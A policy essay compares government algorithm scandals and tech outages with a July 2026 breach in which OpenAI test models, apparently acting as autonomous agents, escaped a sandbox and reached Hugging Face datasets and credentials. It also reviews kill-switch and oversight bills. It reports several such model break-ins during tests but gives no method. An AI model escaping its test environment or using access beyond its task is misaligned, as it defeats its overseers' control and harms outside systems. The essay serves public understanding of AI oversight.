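Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm by averaging people's annual income across fortnights. The benefits agency, Centrelink, based payments on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only their annual income. From 2015, Centrelink divided that annual income by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned every fortnight.

Take a shop assistant who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. To simplify the real rules, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt:

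- Her annual income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000.
- Her average income is A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.
- At that income, her benefit should have been lower by 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 a fortnight.
- Her supposed debt is 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, out of the A$6,500 she received.

Averaging works reliably only for people with steady earnings all year, who are the least likely to need benefits for part of it. The social policy professor Peter Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, notes that it worked particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Centrelink had used averaging before, but the law journal LSJ reports that it did so fairly rarely and usually with the person's agreement. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

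Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging while the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and set no precedent. It gave up only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

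A judge found in 2021 that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The government repaid what it had taken, cancelled the rest and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

For a long time, the scheme did the government little political damage. Scott Morrison had been the social services minister when it was designed, and he won the 2019 election as prime minister while it was still running. After he lost office in 2022, mainly for other reasons, the new Labor government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. Commissioner Catherine Holmes heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In her report, excerpted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she called averaging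 without other evidence "patently unreliable". She also found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denied.

Those responsible faced modest consequences. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department in charge of Centrelink, resigned from a later defence post. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could fine or demote only those still in their jobs. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025. According to Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, the government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

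### The Post Office and a television drama

From 1999 the state-owned British Post Office used Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system. Errors in the system showed money missing from branches when none was. The Post Office made the subpostmasters who ran those branches pay the false shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. About 1,000 people were wrongly convicted by 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

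English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office held most of that evidence. It also told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems. The Post Office Project quotes the later conclusion of Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry that some senior employees knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors.

*Computer Weekly* published subpostmasters' complaints in 2009. A group of 555 sued, and in December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. But by the end of 2023 the courts had overturned only about a tenth of the convictions, because each person had to bring a separate appeal.

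On 1 January 2024 the broadcaster ITV began showing *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama about the campaign. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised legislation on 10 January, and by 24 May Parliament had passed an act that quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once. Scotland passed its own version soon afterwards.

Careful newspaper readers could have known almost everything in the drama since 2019. But it led millions of people to learn about the injustice in the same week, so it worked much like one of Birkland's focusing events, although the harm was neither sudden nor new. A proposal was also ready, as the government's advisory board on Horizon compensation had recommended overturning all the convictions only weeks earlier. Ministers faced an election, and hardly anybody was prepared to defend the prosecutions.

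The act dealt with past convictions but left the presumption about computers in place. A year after the drama, the government was still consulting on whether to change it. Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* puts compensation at over £1.2 billion for 9,100 people. In July 2026, Sir Wyn Williams was still working on the rest of his report (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). The police are waiting for that before recommending charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

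### Two sudden failures

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes, an event known as the Flash Crash. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000. A fund manager had used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price later. The program sold at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms, which also used software, passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

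The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved new rules on 10 June, five weeks later. The rules required exchanges to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. The SEC already had authority over the exchanges' rules, so Congress did not need to pass a law.

The SEC also acted before it had settled the cause. The official report came out at the end of September, and in 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash. A pause could help whatever the cause, and there was some evidence that it would, because the fall in the futures market had stopped after an automatic five-second pause. However, nearly 1,300 pauses on one chaotic morning in August 2015 made some funds harder to price.

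On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

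Little new law followed the CrowdStrike outage. A CrowdStrike executive apologised at a House of Representatives committee hearing in September, but Congress passed no statute in response. The European Union had already adopted rules on banks' technology suppliers in 2022. Britain's government had announced a cybersecurity bill two days before the outage, so the outage cannot have prompted it.

CrowdStrike admitted the mistake on the same day, which left little for an inquiry to uncover. It also adopted the most obvious remedy, releasing updates to a few customers before everyone else. Most of the direct losses fell on companies that could sue, as Delta Air Lines did. No single regulator was in charge of software that ran in airports, banks and hospitals, so no agency could write a rule for all of them, as the SEC could for securities markets.

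### What separates the scandals from the outages

| Case | Identifiable victims | State responsible | Long concealment or denial | Who could change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits | Families | Yes | Yes | The cabinet, which was also to blame |
| Robodebt | Benefit recipients | Yes | Yes | The government, which was also to blame |
| Horizon | Subpostmasters | Yes, as owner | Yes | Parliament; courts only case by case |
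| Flash Crash | Few | No | No | An independent regulator |
| CrowdStrike | Mostly companies | No | No | No single body |

Officials who already have the power to act respond quickly only if they are not defending their own conduct. The Dutch cabinet could have ended all-or-nothing repayment at any time, and eventually did so by decree, but for years its own officials applied the rule. The SEC had no such conflict because it could admit that the market had failed without admitting that it had ruined anyone itself.

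Concealment made the scandals worse because it let the number of victims grow and gave the press and the opposition something to expose besides a technical fault. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists the ways organisations resist complaints about algorithms, including denying responsibility, playing down the harm and making strategic concessions to gain time. All three appear in the Dutch case.

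An automated system can harm identifiable people, with the state responsible, without causing a political crisis. In Arkansas, a state algorithm gave disabled people too few hours of home care, and the state replaced it in 2019 after court rulings against it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes a similar formula that a court also struck down, and SyRI, a Dutch welfare-fraud detection system that judges halted in 2020. None of these cases brought down a government. Courts stopped the systems, whereas in the three big scandals they upheld the practice, had no chance to set a precedent, or convicted the victims. A working appeal system probably reduces the political risk to ministers as well as the harm to citizens.

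The five cases can't show which factor matters most, because victims, state responsibility and concealment occurred together in three of them and were largely missing from the other two. The Boeing 737 MAX case helps separate these factors. It involved identifiable victims and concealment, but a private company had built the faulty software, and it led to a new law without a political crisis. This suggests state responsibility is the factor that puts ministers at risk, although even in the Netherlands the risk was small.

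An AI system that wrongly decides benefit claims for years without attracting attention would be more dangerous to a government than one that shuts down airports for a day. It would also be less likely to lead quickly to new rules, because the officials best placed to notice the problem would also have the most to lose by admitting it.

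## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the political response

The Hugging Face breach had almost none of the features that made the benefit scandals dangerous to governments. A private company ran the AI models, the breach injured nobody, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days after the breach became public. Even so, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two substantial AI safety bills within the next two days. Neither had become law by the start of December.

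Nobody could have selected this case for its outcome, because the outcome is still open. It is not typical, though, because very few AI incidents get so much attention.

### Competing readings of the breach

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that models it had been testing, including an unreleased one, were responsible. The agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had altered the models and datasets that users download from its site.

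People began arguing at once about how much the breach mattered, much as Boin and colleagues would have expected. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes Nate Soares, co-author of a book warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, who called the breach a "warning shot" and a reason to stop making models smarter. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was calmer, pointing out that the same abilities help defenders and that investors take OpenAI's stories about dangerous models as a sign that its models are powerful. Other sceptics noted that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, so the result should not have been very surprising.

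More cases soon followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models. These cases made it harder to dismiss the July breach as one company's blunder, just as the second 737 MAX crash made it harder to blame a careless airline. But they also happened during tests, so people could still play them down as laboratory accidents.

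### Two bills on 23 July

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would apply to any system that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned the company offering it at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down.

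Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or shut down the system after such an incident. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The posted draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), gives the company 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

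Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. It relies more on inspection, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Large developers would publish a safety plan and pay for an annual independent audit of whether they followed it. The very largest would also hire a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one.

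The two bills conflict as written. The FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary the only federal official who could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, while the Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to another department.

Some people who favour regulation also doubt that a kill switch is the right priority. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC News that AI systems could not yet seize computers and resist being shut down. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Gates would prefer compulsory monitoring. Gates's point fits the breach fairly well, since the problem was that the models got out of a test, not that nobody could turn them off.

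### Why the breach might not have counted

The Kill Switch Act's sponsors cited the breach as an example of the danger, but their bill might not cover it. A "covered incident" must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began during a structured test of hacking ability. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* also points out that the breach helped spur the bill but might not qualify under it.

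A government lawyer could argue that the test, and with it the draft bill's exemption for red-teaming, ended when the agents left the sandbox. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were plainly not part of one. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still trying to solve the test, and that the draft also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. It is also unclear whether the bill would apply to an unreleased model, because it covers companies that make a system available to others.

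The exemption has a sensible purpose, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and a company that had to report every instance might test less. But the drafters could have exempted misbehaviour that stays inside the test while covering anything that affects an outsider. The draft would let the department revise each year which companies and systems the law covers, but not the definition of an incident, so only Congress could close the gap.

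California's law has a different gap, because most of its reporting categories cover only incidents that cause actual harm. Even a compulsory report might not have revealed much. Existing state laws require little more than the date and a short summary, as Arnold and Llerena point out. They propose letting regulators demand details, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and how long the company took to notice. They would also extend reporting to models that only the developer uses, because those are likely to be the most capable and may have fewer safeguards.

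The FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering the breach. It lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident even if no harm results, and apparently does not exempt tests. Its emergency powers are much narrower, requiring an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, likewise observes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Had the law been in force in July, the commerce department would probably have received a report about the breach but could not have restricted the models on that basis alone.

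### An autumn of talks

Congress introduced bills faster than it voted on them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

In the Senate, the Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating an AI bill with Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to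 prevent those risks. The senators disagreed mainly about who should run the safety tests.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections. A lawsuit on 29 September and a Senate hearing the next day did not lead to a new law. Earlier in September, the Senate had blocked a simpler proposal from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to install an emergency shutdown.

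Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in Congress in mid-September to President Donald Trump's opposition to regulation. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

Trump then changed his tone more than his position on legislation. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according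 to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

A president can create a task force without Congress and without imposing any duty on companies, so a task force suits a leader who wants to show concern about a danger but does not want a new regulator.

### State laws and the next Congress

The hardest question in Congress is whether a federal law should preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state rules for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

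As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. It would leave alone state laws that protect children or regulate how people use AI. The bill fills California's reporting gap better than any other, but as introduced it would also have prevented the state from filling that gap itself.

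Companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, which gives them a reason to accept a federal law that preempts state laws. Supporters of state laws fear that a weak federal standard would stop states from requiring more. Congress had the same argument over oil spills before the *Exxon Valdez* accident, and the states won it afterward.

Proposals in Congress now also leave states more room to regulate. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. On the same day Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes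 the act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

Jacobs complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. The summer's incidents had become part of the case for regulation. But the elections on 3 November probably explain the shift on state laws better than the breach does. The Democrats won both chambers, so they had less reason to accept a compromise they could improve on in January.

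| Proposal | Would the breach be reportable? | Effect on stronger state laws | Position at the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful, because it began in a structured test | No general override in the posted draft | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a loss of control | Overrides them in three areas; the revised outline would keep them | Introduced in July; no text yet for the revision |
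| SAFE AI Act | Depends on the final wording | Keeps them | Outline only |
| Senate draft | Unknown | Overrides them | Talks stalled in September; text never published |

Any bill that hasn't passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before then. At about 15 pages, it could be added to a much larger bill, which is how the right-to-know law of 1986 and the aircraft certification law of 2020 passed. If it doesn't pass, he will be in a good position to try again, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and that he would reject any bill that stopped states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

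Control of both chambers won't be enough if Trump refuses to sign. Before the elections he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if the Republicans lost. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes. This helps to explain why nearly all these proposals have sponsors from both parties. Giella calls AI one of the few subjects on which the parties might still work together.

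### What was under way before July

Most of the policies in the bills were older than the breach, although the order in which the two became public suggests that one led to the other. Bullock traces the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI began to take them seriously.

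The government had also acted before the breach. In June Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for officials to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before public release. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a White House order on AI security and a new safety bill in Illinois came before Obernolte and Trahan's draft of 4 June. Their offices later described the FRONTIER Act as part of that earlier framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

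The Kill Switch Act also seems to have been nearly ready before the breach became public. Its posted draft is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure and eight before OpenAI's. The drafters were therefore not responding to public alarm, though they may have written it after the breach itself. This timing would also explain the exemption for tests. The drafters had probably been thinking of failures in systems already on sale, and the sponsors did not rewrite the bill to fit the breach.

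The breach may have affected some details of the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the June draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while the July bill gave them 72 hours. The final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is stamped the morning of 22 July. That left just enough time after OpenAI's disclosure to shorten a deadline, but far too little to devise a national system of audits. The sponsors may also have decided on the shorter deadline before the disclosure.

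This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. A supporter quoted in the FRONTIER Act's press release tied the bill to that week's breach, calling it "exactly the kind of incident" that should not be kept private. Without the breach, both bills would probably still have appeared in 2026, though perhaps not on the same day and certainly with less publicity.

The most forceful federal action of the summer also came before the breach. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The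 department lifted the controls later that month.

Two models went offline because of a report about a weakness. When an actual break-in happened a month later, the White House at first only monitored the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). One likely reason is that the department already had a legal power that suited a product on sale to foreigners, but no obvious equivalent for an experiment inside a company. If so, the speed of the response depended on which powers officials already had, as with the market pauses after the Flash Crash, rather than on how much harm had occurred.

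The companies have changed some of their practices. OpenAI said it was strengthening its protections around training and tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, after Anthropic committed to do the same. These changes resemble the nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island, but the nuclear companies inspected each other through a shared body, while each AI company chooses its own inspectors.

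Anthropic's delay in training its next model is a weaker example of the breach's effects. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay. A company has some reason to prefer that explanation, and Anthropic had disclosed its own break-ins only months before. Still, his statement is the most direct evidence available, and it counts against treating the delay as an effect of the breach.

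### Public opinion before and after

Most Americans wanted AI regulation well before July. In a spring 2025 survey for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and security, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 58% of U.S. adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

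In October, after the breach, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported the finding in its title. Just before the November elections, a poll by the Alliance for Secure AI found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who supported AI safety. That figure may overstate support, because the alliance campaigns for AI safety policies and few people would tell a pollster that they were against safety.

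The 80% support in 2025 and 81% in 2026 don't show whether the breach changed public opinion, because the pollsters asked different questions of different groups. For a fair test, pollsters would have had to ask the same question just before and just after 21 July. Even then, a question about support might miss the effect, because support was already so high that it had little room to rise. The breach could have had a larger effect on how much people cared about an opinion they already held. A survey could measure that by asking people to name the most important problems facing the country.

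Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the alliance, told Newsweek that people had called the vote the "AI election" and that voters had rejected the big technology companies. He wanted that result, and his reading of it is generous. The president's party loses seats in most midterm elections, and voters had many reasons besides AI to vote as they did. The result changed the prospects of AI legislation whether or not AI had much to do with it.

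### Responses in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act exempts research and testing, but it could still help regulators elsewhere. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries that sign a secrecy agreement. American officials might therefore learn about an American company's incidents from European authorities before their own laws require a report.

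British government testers reported a separate incident, which Anthropic did not include in its count of four. One advantage of having public officials test models is that news of an incident doesn't depend on the developer's willingness to publish it.

China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), published that month in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The warning could well refer to the summer's break-ins. But an AI law had been on the Chinese government's legislative agenda since 2023, so the breach can at most have sped it up.

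### How to judge an unfinished case

The breach has prompted much political activity but no federal statute. California's attorney general is investigating, its governor wants stronger rules, and Washington has a new task force and many proposed bills. This is the lowest grade of regulatory change. The breach has not led to a political crisis. No official had approved the test, no minister had vouched for it, and there were no bereaved families to ask why the government had let it happen.

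It is too early to call the lack of a federal statute a failure. The American laws that followed the famous industrial accidents took 8 to 22 months, and by early December fewer than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. The two years that Birkland considers usual would run until July 2028. Legislation could take longer because nobody died, but Three Mile Island transformed the nuclear industry without causing any deaths.

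If Congress does pass a law in 2027, it will be hard to say how much the breach contributed, because other developments could also explain the vote. In November a series of outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, among others. Clayton said that investigators had found no cyberattack or coordinated foreign operation, but the outages added to fears about how much people depend on AI and other software. Congress will also have a new majority, and there may be further incidents.

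The law's wording might reveal more about the breach's influence than the date it passed. After the elixir deaths, Congress added a new-drug section to the 1938 law. The equivalent here would be a duty to report any incident in which a model under test affects an outside system, even if nobody is hurt. If the law still exempted structured testing, that would suggest the breach had helped win support for a proposal but had done little to change it.

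## Other AI incidents and what followed them

Unlike the Hugging Face breach, some AI incidents have killed or humiliated people. Officials sometimes responded within days, though the fastest responses did not always last. Their responses depended on who the victims were, how clearly people could trace the harm to an AI system, and which authority already had the power to act.

### The Uber death of 2018

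On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each switch, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

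The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait a second before braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms, and relied on the operator to take over. She was looking down towards her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also faults Uber's safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

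Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's testing in the state and, in a letter to Uber, called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put safety first, as Fortune (2018) reported. Less than three weeks before the crash, he had signed an order allowing cars to drive with nobody inside. That made him an obvious person to blame, but he won re-election comfortably that November. Uber resumed testing in December, and a year later it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, according to the NTSB.

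When Herzberg was killed, Congress already had a bill on driverless cars. It was mainly a bill the industry wanted, and it would have overridden some state rules. Her death gave its opponents a strong argument, though they had others. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* recounts that the bill had failed by the end of 2018.

The federal road safety regulator did not order companies to report crashes until 2021. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), earlier versions of a House bill on driverless cars, from 2017 and 2021, never became law. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a newer House proposal that would make crash reporting for driverless trucks and buses more formal.

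### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

A hit-and-run driver had started the accident, and Cruise could truthfully have said so. Instead, its staff gave federal officials an account the next morning that did not mention that the company's robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. They tried to play a video, but technical problems cut out the part that showed the dragging. Cruise's written report also omitted it, and the company did not correct the report after sending the full video. In November 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a $500,000 fine (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

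California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. The department gave two reasons in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023): the cars were unsafe, and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise never got those permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service.

Uber's fatal crash led to a pause in its test programme, but a crash that only injured someone helped to end Cruise's business. Cruise's concealment probably explains much of the difference, although the company was also losing a great deal of money.

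The more lasting change came from a problem the DMV had noticed before the crash. In August 2023, Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Since April 2026, the DMV has been able to impose such limits itself. The same regulations also benefited the industry by opening California's roads to heavy driverless trucks.

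In November 2026, the DMV took the more limited step of banning Waymo from California freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" on those roads (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five of the areas, out of 13, where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to choose between a full suspension and another voluntary deal.

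The Uber and Cruise cases are unusual. Companies reported 1,352 driverless-car crashes in California between 2021 and June 2026, but according to the California State Assembly, the DMV had taken action against only two companies by then. Many of the crashes were minor and other drivers caused some of them, but anyone who studied only Uber and Cruise would still badly overestimate how often a crash has wider consequences.

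### Whether the responses reduced incidents

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the number of driverless-car incidents changed after 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three milestones in the technology's spread. It used 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025, and compared the average monthly level in the six months before each event with that in the six months after.

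Even if none of the events had an effect, 17 independent tests would have a 58% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The researchers therefore applied a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

After that correction, none of the 17 events had a significant effect, and only six moved incidents in the direction the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that companies react to a bad crash so fast that the next six months include both the alarm and the recovery.

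That may be right, but the data could hardly have shown an effect, because most months had no incidents and none had more than four. Herzberg's death and Uber's suspension of testing fell in the same month, so the method gives identical results for both.

The number of incidents in the database rose slightly after Cruise suspended its service, because press coverage surged. But in the crash reports that companies must file with the DMV, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. They fell mostly because Cruise's cars were off the road, not because driverless cars had become safer.

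Abraham and colleagues also examined 22 measures against deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). They adjusted the number of incidents for public interest and for how widely available the tools were. Deepfake incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months of data, whereas driverless-car incidents had risen after notorious crashes and then fallen back. International declarations and the European Union's AI Act made no detectable difference to deepfake incidents. A stricter TikTok policy in August 2020 coincided with a significant fall in incidents.

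Their explanation is that a few companies run driverless cars under government permits, so a regulator knows whom to contact, while anonymous users can copy deepfake software thousands of times. This is persuasive, but the TikTok result is weak support for it. The database recorded only two or three deepfake incidents every ten months at the time, so a three-month comparison depends on about one incident on each side.

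### Chatbots and young people

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had died at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT about suicide.

Between the two lawsuits, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, and Garcia campaigned for it. It passed its final votes by 33 to 3 and 59 to 1, and Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, about a year after Garcia sued. The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should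 take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it might keep minors from using chatbots altogether.

State attorneys general can already sue companies that mislead consumers, so they did not have to wait for new laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states did so on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

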